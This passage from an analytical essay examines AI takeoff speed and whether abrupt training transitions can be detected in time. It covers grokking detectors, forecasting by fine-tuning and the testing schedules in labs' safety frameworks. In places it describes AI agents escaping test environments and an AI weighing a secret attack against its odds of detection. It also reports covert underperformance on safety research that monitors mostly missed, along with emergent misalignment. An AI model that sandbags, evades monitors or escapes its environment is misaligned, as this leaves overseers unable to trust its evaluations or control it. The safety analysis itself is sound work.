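If the window still ran from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the transition would begin 12 minutes into the run and end at minute 24. Larger batches would probably delay it, but it would still come very early. The model would then have nearly 100 days of pretraining left, followed by reinforcement learning, testing and perhaps months of waiting for release. Customers couldn't tell from the finished product whether the transition had taken 12 minutes or 12 hours.

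A late transition might also be much slower. Induction heads formed while the number of tokens seen doubled, and the grammatical transition in BERT happened while the number of steps grew by half. If a transition near the end of the 100-day run also needed training to grow by half, it would start on about day 67 and take 33 days. This assumes that later transitions last longer, which nobody has established for frontier models. Mode-hopping is a clear counterexample, because OLMo3's score collapsed within 20 billion tokens after more than 2 trillion, an increase in training of less than 1%. The same number of tokens would take 96 minutes in the assumed run. But in mode-hopping a model switches between methods it already has, and building a new ability may take much longer.

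Whether the change takes minutes or weeks, it affects takeoff only through what the model does or what people do with it. It might produce a model that speeds up AI research. Suppose a transition late in training raises the model's boost to researchers' productivity from 1.6-fold to fourfold. If progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's calculation, research would speed up by a factor of √(4 ÷ 1.6), or about 1.6. Work that would have taken six months would take just under four. That would be a major acceleration, but its effects would appear over months, and only after staff began to use the model.

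The other possibility is that the model acts before anyone evaluates it. This is unlikely in ordinary pretraining, when the network only predicts the next token. But reinforcement learning can let a model run programs, use tools and carry out long tasks while its weights are still changing. AI agents have already escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If a model became much better at this between two evaluations, the calendar time of the transition would matter directly, and even a 12-minute change could have effects before the developer tested the new checkpoint.

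For this reason, a transition during reinforcement learning may matter more for takeoff than an equally abrupt one early in pretraining. Its importance depends on what the model can reach during training and how much damage it could do before someone stopped it.

### From small steps between releases to gradual takeoff

The second argument uses the history of released models:

1. New frontier models usually improve on their predecessors by modest amounts.
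2. The tests that show this measure the abilities that matter for takeoff.
3. Progress will continue in steps of about this size until AI is far beyond human ability.
4. The world will therefore live with slightly weaker systems before it has to deal with overwhelmingly powerful ones.

The conclusion matters because those weaker systems would give people time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a gradual takeoff, researchers could test AI slightly below human level, and governments could see what was happening before the situation became desperate.

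The first premise is mostly right for recent models. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model set the record on Epoch AI's index about every seven or eight weeks, by around two points on average. Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 were larger jumps, but they were only months ahead of the trend.

Successive releases can differ greatly in size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many, according to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. GPT-3 could do some arithmetic that GPT-2 could not. Suppose accuracy on some task follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 5% to 95% as a model becomes 100 times larger. A company that increased size by a factor of about 3.2 each time would see scores of 5%, 19%, 50%, 81% and 95%. A company that made the whole increase at once would see only 5% and 95%. The curve is equally smooth in both cases, but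 the second company's customers would get no intermediate model.

The same problem could return if companies kept their best models for their own research. The companies could then go through several intermediate stages before outsiders saw any of those stages.

Frequent releases don't remove the difficulty with the third premise, because a small change in ability can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* illustrates this with nuclear fission. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 more, the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, even though the process inside the atoms is the same.

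AI research could have a similar threshold. Suppose that an advance of one unit helps AI to produce another r units, those help to produce r² more, and so on. When r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If three successive models have an r of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, one unit of progress eventually becomes 2, 3.3 and 10 units. If the next model has an r of 1.1, the total grows until shortages of computing power or ideas stop it. Each model raises r by 0.2, so a forecaster who looked only at the size of the steps would see nothing unusual about the last one.

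Takeoff can still be gradual after r crosses the threshold. At an r of 1.1, each round produces 10% more progress than the one before, so progress per round doubles in a little over seven rounds. If each round requires a new training run and takes three months, the doubling takes about 22 months. If a round takes a day, the doubling takes about a week. The threshold argument is a good reason not to expect the future to resemble the past, but takeoff would be sudden only if r rose well above 1 or the rounds were very short.

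Incentives can also create a threshold. If an AI values a successful secret attack at 1 and getting caught at −9, and has a probability p of avoiding detection, attacking is worth p − 9(1 − p) to it. This is negative at 89% and positive at 91%, so a tiny improvement in concealment would switch it from not attacking to attacking. Gradualists expect to see failed attempts before that, by AIs that are bad at deception or overestimate their chances. This seems likely if there are many different systems, but less likely if the first one capable of an attack judges its chances well.

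*takes on takeoff* distinguishes two kinds of threshold. In the first, a larger network begins to think by a different mechanism, as in grokking but on a much larger scale. In the second, it has more of what earlier networks had, enough to change its behaviour. Either could look like a jump to outsiders. The second leaves more hope that safety methods developed on earlier models would still work, because the internal structure has changed less.

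### Small trials before large runs

Researchers usually try a new method on small models first, which is one reason to expect smooth progress despite these thresholds. The method may work badly at first, improve over several versions, and overtake the old one only as it receives more resources. OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, about ten months before it released o1-preview, which customers saw as a new kind of model.

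Small trials can also make releases more abrupt, because the improvements they uncover can accumulate between large training runs. Suppose a company discovers one improvement a month, each of which makes training 5% more efficient. If it trained a frontier model every month, each discovery would make a small difference. If it trains only one a year because large runs are expensive, the twelve improvements arrive together and multiply efficiency by 1.05^12, or about 1.8, even though the company's knowledge grew gradually.

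A method may also fail in every small trial and then work in a large model. *takes on takeoff* considers this an important possible source of discontinuity, because many ideas don't work at small scale and it is very hard to know which will work with more compute. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the smallest transformers never succeeded, which suggests that this can happen.

Even so, the first success is often weak, as it was for Du and colleagues' models with loss just below the threshold. A company that tripled its compute from one run to the next would probably notice a method starting to work before it worked very well, but one that multiplied its compute by 100 could miss that stage. A hundredfold increase in one step is unlikely for the largest frontier runs because they are so expensive, though better algorithms could have the same effect with much less warning.

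Small trials are a fairly good reason to expect gradual progress with known methods. They are a weaker reason when AI does the research, because a company could then test, improve and scale up a new idea much faster.

### Observations that would change the odds

The table gives rough judgements of how much some possible observations should change the odds. "Weakly" means an observation is up to about 1.5 times as likely before one kind of takeoff as before the other, "moderately" means up to about three times, and "strongly" means more than that.

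| Observation | Takeoff it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow skill appears abruptly during training | Sudden | Very weakly |
| Many unrelated abilities rise together within hours, late in a frontier run | Sudden | Strongly |
| Closely spaced checkpoints from several frontier runs show steady gains in broad abilities | Gradual | Moderately |
| One release is several months ahead of trend, then progress returns to the old rate | Sudden | Weakly |
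| One release is years ahead of trend on many different measures | Sudden | Strongly |
| Frequent releases stay near the trend while AI does little of the research | Gradual | Weakly |
| Frequent releases stay near an unchanged trend while AI does most of the research | Gradual | Strongly |

The argument from training runs lacks an example of a broad transition that turned a frontier model from modestly useful to overwhelmingly capable. The sudden rise in many abilities would be strong evidence because it would provide one. To be convincing, the rise would have to appear in log-probabilities as well as accuracy, and remain in later checkpoints. Otherwise, scoring or mode-hopping could explain it.

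Steady improvement across checkpoints would be only moderate evidence for a gradual takeoff. It would show that existing methods build broad ability gradually, but a new architecture or a new kind of reinforcement learning could build it suddenly. The evidence would be stronger if it included the first runs to use a major new method.

The last two rows differ because of the feedback from AI to AI research. Both sides expect steady progress while humans do nearly all the work, so seeing it is very weak evidence for either. If AI took over most of the work and progress still didn't speed up, that would suggest that computing power or the difficulty of new ideas was limiting the feedback. Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence against such a limit, though its size is uncertain and a roughly twofold increase is still compatible with a takeoff that lasts years.

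Accelerating progress can also make takeoff fast without any generation jump. Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year and the rate doubles every year. After four years, the rate is 224 points a year, and each monthly model release adds nearly 19 points. That is sixteen months of progress at the original rate, although each release is exactly on the accelerating trend.

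## Whether transitions during training warn developers in time

A developer who wants warning of an abrupt change needs something to measure that moves before the model's behaviour does. Total loss is a poor candidate because most transitions barely affect it, and the progress measures for modular addition work only for someone who already has the finished circuit. Researchers have proposed other signals that a developer could compute while a run is still going. To be useful as a warning, a signal has to meet four conditions:

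- It comes before the change.
- It identifies the ability that is about to appear.
- It produces few false alarms.
- It leaves enough time to act.

The third condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because dangerous transitions are presumably rare. Suppose one checkpoint in 200 comes shortly before such a transition, and a signal goes off at 90% of those checkpoints and at 5% of the others. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real. With about eleven false alarms for each real one, staff may start to investigate alarms less carefully.

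### Detectors for grokking

Grokking is a convenient test case because the long plateau before the network generalises leaves room for a warning. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for one in the curvature of the loss. At regular intervals, Xu calculated where the weights would end up after a training step on one batch of examples, A, followed by a step on another, B, and then where the same two steps would lead in the opposite order. Where the loss slopes evenly, both orders lead to the same place. Where it curves, they usually don't. The measure is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the steps:

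D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| ÷ (|step on A| × |step on B|)

The alarm goes off when D exceeds 20 and is also more than ten times its value early in training.

Xu trained small transformers on six kinds of arithmetic modulo 97, with three random seeds for each. The networks generalised on four of the six. In all 12 of those runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on unseen examples reached 90%. The average lead was 1,117 steps, roughly 40% of the time the networks took to generalise.

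On the other two tasks the networks never generalised, but curvature still rose to 30–50 times its early value. In the successful runs it rose more than 500-fold. The two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards, but they overlap early on, when a developer would need to distinguish them. If all six unsuccessful runs set off the alarm, a third of the alarms in this experiment were false.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) tried the same detector on two other tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, it reads a string of brackets and works out how deeply nested each position is. The detector gave between 200 and 112,000 steps of warning, but one SCAN run generalised without triggering it.

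The alarm is also a poor predictor of when the change will come. Two SCAN runs that differed only in random seed both triggered it at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Xu fits a power law to the SCAN runs, in which t is the step at which the network generalises:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

Because the exponent is above 1, the lead takes up a larger share of slower runs, which Xu counts as an advantage. But the formula can't hold for runs longer than about 39,000 steps, because it would put the alarm before the start of training. In the slowest run, which took 115,000 steps, the alarm actually came at step 3,000. An alarm that goes off near the start of every slow run gives very little information about when the transition will come.

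Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how neatly the network sorts examples internally. The method takes the vectors from the network's second-to-last layer for a set of unseen examples and groups them by correct answer:

ratio = average squared distance between group centres ÷ average squared distance of examples from their own centre

If the centres are typically 3 units apart and examples lie 3 units from their own centre, the ratio is 1. If the centres move to 6 units apart and the examples move to 2 units from their own centre, the ratio rises to 9. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

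In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before the network generalised, and 950 steps before on average. Golwala compared the alarm with two older signals. The overall size of the weights changed too late in every run, by 450 steps on average. The running average of the gradient ranged from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 steps late.

The alarm's lead shrinks as the training data grow. When the network trained on 20% of the multiplication table, the alarm came 3,400 steps before the change. It came 500 steps before the change at 30%, 500 steps after it at 40%, and at the same time at 50%. Golwala reasonably replies that with ample data there is hardly any plateau left to detect. Still, the result is discouraging for early warning in language models, which see most of their training text only once and so are probably closer to the case with ample data.

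A third detector tracks how evenly the network's internal vectors spread over the available directions. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, calculate

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k ÷ ln d

where d is the number of directions and p_k is the share of the variation that lies along the k-th. H is 1 if the variation is perfectly even and 0 if it all lies along a single direction. In ten runs on modular addition, a rapid fall in H came before the network generalised every time, with an average lead of 1,020 steps.

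On a second task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the alarm missed five of ten runs because those networks generalised too quickly for a detector that needs about 1,000 steps of measurements. It also gave false alarms in simpler networks without attention, where H fell in the same way but the networks never generalised.

Truong and colleagues also try to forecast the date of the change:

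steps remaining = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

When H is 0.709, the formula predicts that the network will generalise in about 5,500 steps. The 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either way, so the change could be 11,500 steps away or already due. The paper reports an average error of about 3%, but that figure comes from forecasts made one step before the network generalised, which is too late to be much use. The formula also relies on the number 0.609, the average value of H when networks generalised in earlier runs of the same task. The average was 0.655 on the rearrangement task, so someone training a new kind of model for the first time wouldn't know which number to use.

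So all three detectors usually meet the first condition on the small tasks their designers chose, but none meets the second, because they signal that a network is reorganising without identifying which ability will result. The researchers knew the ability in advance only because each network was learning a single task.

### From steps to hours

A training step in Golwala's experiment took 3.31 milliseconds, so the average warning lasted about three seconds. Steps in a frontier run take much longer. If each takes 10 seconds, a 100-day run has 864,000 steps, and the leads convert as follows:

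| Detector | Lead in steps | Lead in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, shortest arithmetic run | 600 | 1.7 |
| Sorting of examples, average | 950 | 2.6 |
| Evenness of directions, average | 1,020 | 2.8 |
| Curvature, longest arithmetic run | 1,600 | 4.4 |

This assumes that the lead is the same number of steps in a large model, but there is no evidence that it is. If the lead instead stays at 40% of the time before the transition, a transition at the end of a 100-day run would come with 40 days of warning. No one has measured the lead in a large run, so even its order of magnitude is a guess.

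The length of the lead matters less than it seems, because the developer can pause training. If a program pauses the run whenever the alarm goes off, two hours of warning are as useful as forty days.

The cost of pausing then depends on how long staff need to investigate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among large AI developers, comparisons on automated benchmarks take days, and checking whether a model has specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm takes a few days to a couple of weeks. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a company that paused for a week at every alarm would leave its chips idle for about twelve weeks per real warning. No company would keep that up for long, so false alarms are a bigger problem than short lead times.

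A short warning time can be enough for an automatic response to delay a transition, at least in Golwala's experiments. When weight decay was cut to a tenth as soon as the alarm went off, the networks generalised at about step 16,300 on average instead of 5,600. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept two of three networks from generalising within the 20,000-step run.

### The local learning coefficient

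Other signals don't depend on a network having memorised its training set first. The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings do the same thing. It describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights around their current values. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the current one. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

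V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. With one weight x and a loss of x², every setting within √ε of zero qualifies, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of x⁴ the valley has a flatter floor, and λ is 1/4. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary a lot without doing harm, so in this sense the network's solution is simple.

Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced a practical estimate in 2023. They let the weights wander at random near their current values, with a pull towards low loss, and record how much higher the loss is on average:

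λ ≈ (n ÷ ln n) × (average loss nearby − current loss)

Here n is the number of training examples. If n is a million and the loss is 0.001 higher on average, λ is about 72.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a small two-layer language model. It changed in stages separated by level stretches. The stages corresponded to learning common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then the parts of induction heads. A strength of the method is that researchers don't need to know in advance what the model is learning, but for the same reason, the coefficient doesn't identify the ability. The researchers also drew the boundaries between stages from the completed curve, and a level stretch is visible only once the curve has stayed level for a while. The coefficient is therefore a good way to find transitions in a finished run, but there is little evidence that it can warn of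 one.

The theory does contain something closer to a forecast. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a more complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than the current one and a coefficient 10 higher. An ideal Bayesian learner switches to it when 0.001n exceeds 10 ln n, at about n = 117,000 examples. To predict this switch, a developer would need to know the coefficient of a solution that the network hasn't found yet. Ordinary training can also stay with the old solution long after an ideal learner would have switched.

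In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) look for transitions in what a model writes. They give the same prompt to checkpoints from just before and just after a given point in training, and calculate how reliably an ideal judge could tell which group wrote a given text. The score is 0 if the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 if the judge is always right. A peak in the score during training marks a transition. In the Pythia models, the peaks came at different times for different prompts.

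This method can also find changes that nobody thought to test for, provided that one of the prompts reveals them. But it needs checkpoints from both sides of the change, so it can't give advance warning. The changes it finds may be trivial. When Arnold and colleagues varied a number in the prompt instead of the training step, Pythia's output changed abruptly as the number went from 2020 to 2021, probably because its tokenizer stores numbers just below 2021 as one token and splits those from 2021 onwards into two.

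### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning weaker models

The most promising way to meet the second condition requires the developer to choose an ability in advance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tune models on a task where they score no better than chance when prompted with a few worked examples. After fine-tuning, a model may do better than chance. In effect, fine-tuning raises the loss threshold for the ability so that weaker models can reach it, and more fine-tuning data raises it further.

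This allows the researchers to work backwards. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, find the threshold for each amount, and extrapolate to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Their formulas are

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

E = C + k × (ln D)^α

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the threshold, B is the score from guessing, and D is the number of examples. The other parameters are fitted to the data. For example, suppose α is 1, and the threshold is a loss of 2.3 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.2 with 400. With five examples in a prompt, the threshold should then be about 2.01. A developer whose model has reached a loss of 2.1 would expect the ability to appear soon, even though the model still scores at chance.

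Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored at or near chance, to predict where larger versions would begin to succeed. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold. The researchers then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On a broad exam and on school mathematics, they could forecast the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the compute used for the first model to show it. On common-sense questions and grammar judgements, they needed about half.

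A 100-day run at a steady pace uses a quarter of its compute by day 25 and half by day 50. A developer who forecast between those days that an ability would appear at the very end would have 50 to 75 days to prepare without pausing the run. That is far more warning than the grokking detectors give at a fixed number of steps.

The evidence on the third condition is thin. Snell and colleagues chose tasks that larger models were known to master, so the experiment couldn't show how often the method predicts an ability that never arrives. An error of 0.1 in loss also corresponds to a large difference in model size. On the invented loss curve used earlier, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.3, a model with 10 billion parameters finishes training at a loss of about 2.05. Lowering that by 0.1 would take about three times as many parameters.

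For a harder programming benchmark, the method predicted that models in the LLaMA 2 family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so the researchers could not test this prediction.

The developer also needs training examples of the ability, which are easy to find for school mathematics but much harder to find for secretly sabotaging a research project. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there. If it brings out something already there, the weaker model has a hidden version of the ability, and the developer is partly detecting the ability rather than forecasting it.

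### How often developers test

The first versions of the large companies' safety frameworks set numerical intervals for tests during training, based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase, including in the middle of a run, and every three months. In December 2023, OpenAI promised tests at every doubling. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

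Intervals defined by a multiple of effective compute become very long near the end of a run. If the algorithms stay the same, a fourfold increase lasts from day 25 to day 100 of a 100-day run.

| Early framework | Increase between tests | Longest possible gap in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 50 days |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 75 days |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 83 days |

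A detector that gives a few hours of warning would be useless if staff looked at it only on this schedule.

Even these intervals were hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year, it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because staff were still working on ways to bring out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The original policy had also called for tests with a safety margin, which would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. Anthropic said it couldn't make such predictions confidently with its methods, but considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

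The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force in late 2026 instead requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report covers all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic also has 30 days to publish an analysis if it determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of automated research or high-stakes misalignment than any it has publicly analysed. The policy's main sections set no interval for tests during a training run.

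Other frameworks moved in the same direction. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the rule about every doubling and tied its main tests to models the company plans to deploy, including some agents for internal use only. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced its sixfold rule with alert thresholds, which should be low enough that a model can't reach a critical ability before the next round of tests. This is sensible if progress between tests is smooth, but an abrupt transition could carry a model past both the alert threshold and the critical ability at once. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company defines its own trigger points, which might be based on compute, time or stage of development.

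Companies may test more often than their published rules require. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers run quick benchmarks throughout training, or measure how well the model predicts specialised scientific text. Some are starting to build dashboards that show these results in real time, though this isn't yet established practice. An unexpected jump can lead to more thorough testing, tighter security for the rest of the run, or restrictions on who may use the model internally.

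### What a checkpoint test can miss

Frequent tests help only if they show what the model can do. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so it may fail a test even if it could work out the answers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmark results may mean little before fine-tuning, and that it is difficult to predict final abilities from early checkpoints. Reinforcement learning can then make the model much more capable. A test that measured only pretraining loss would have shown hardly any difference between GPT-4o and the far more capable o3.

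Better prompting can reveal an ability without further training. For example, step-by-step reasoning raised the larger PaLM models' scores on Web of Lies from chance to near-perfect. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its early tests hadn't used basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

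A model can also score zero by chance. If it has a 3% success rate, it has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 problems in a test, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts with it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A score of zero on a test of this size is therefore weak reassurance about a harmful ability that needs to work only once.

Developers could address this by giving a checkpoint some of the later training before testing it. Snell and colleagues' results suggest that training on even a few hundred examples of a task can bring out an ability that prompting misses. This costs much more than running a benchmark, and it works only for abilities the developer has thought of. It may also fail if a model deliberately underperforms, a possibility that the Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating when scores are unexpectedly low.

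### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Abrupt changes can also happen after pretraining, and some affect a model's tendencies more than its abilities. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in general. It may give harmful advice on unrelated subjects or say that AI should rule over humans.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found that this can have an abrupt onset. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, but kept its original weights fixed and trained only a small addition to one layer:

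new weights = old weights + b × aᵀ

The vector a determines which inputs trigger the addition, and b determines which direction it pushes the model's internal state. For a while b grew without much effect on unrelated answers. Then b rotated within a short stretch of training, and the gradient peaked at about the same time. When the researchers amplified the addition, the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions also rose abruptly around that point.

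The rotation is easy to measure when fine-tuning changes only two vectors, but much harder to find when it changes billions of weights. It also happens during the transition, so it gives no advance warning. Amplification is more promising, because it might reveal a harmful tendency while the model's answers at normal strength still look mostly fine. A developer would have to act quickly, though, because runs like this one last only a few hundred steps.

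Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of pretraining loss, which measures the same thing from the first step to the last. Reward can rise because the model is getting better at the task or because it has found a way to cheat. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI also reported that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning and that its monitors had mostly missed the underperformance.

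### Detection before deployment

Published frameworks mostly support detecting a transition after it happens but before release. For example, Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview came after the model had acquired its abilities and before most staff could use it. If a test like this works, customers are as safe as they would have been with an advance warning.

In ordinary pretraining, when the network only predicts text, discovering a dangerous ability late is nearly as good as a warning, both for the developer and for everyone else. Staff can still secure the weights, go back to an earlier checkpoint or stop training. The main exception is theft, since someone could steal the weights before the developer knew they needed better protection.

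During reinforcement learning with access to tools, a model can act after a transition but before developers test it. The Frontier Model Forum singles out autonomy and deception as abilities that could be dangerous before deployment, deception because it can undermine the tests. Developers can reverse the change in the weights by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but this wouldn't undo what the model had already done elsewhere, such as breaking into another company's systems.

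The important measure is how long a changed model can act before anyone knows it has changed. With only one thorough assessment at the end of training, this could be weeks. If each training step takes 10 seconds and an automated test runs every 1,000 steps, it is at most 2.8 hours plus the length of the test. A developer could shorten it further by cutting off the model's tools at each checkpoint until the automated test is complete. This would slow training somewhat but wouldn't require anyone to predict the transition.
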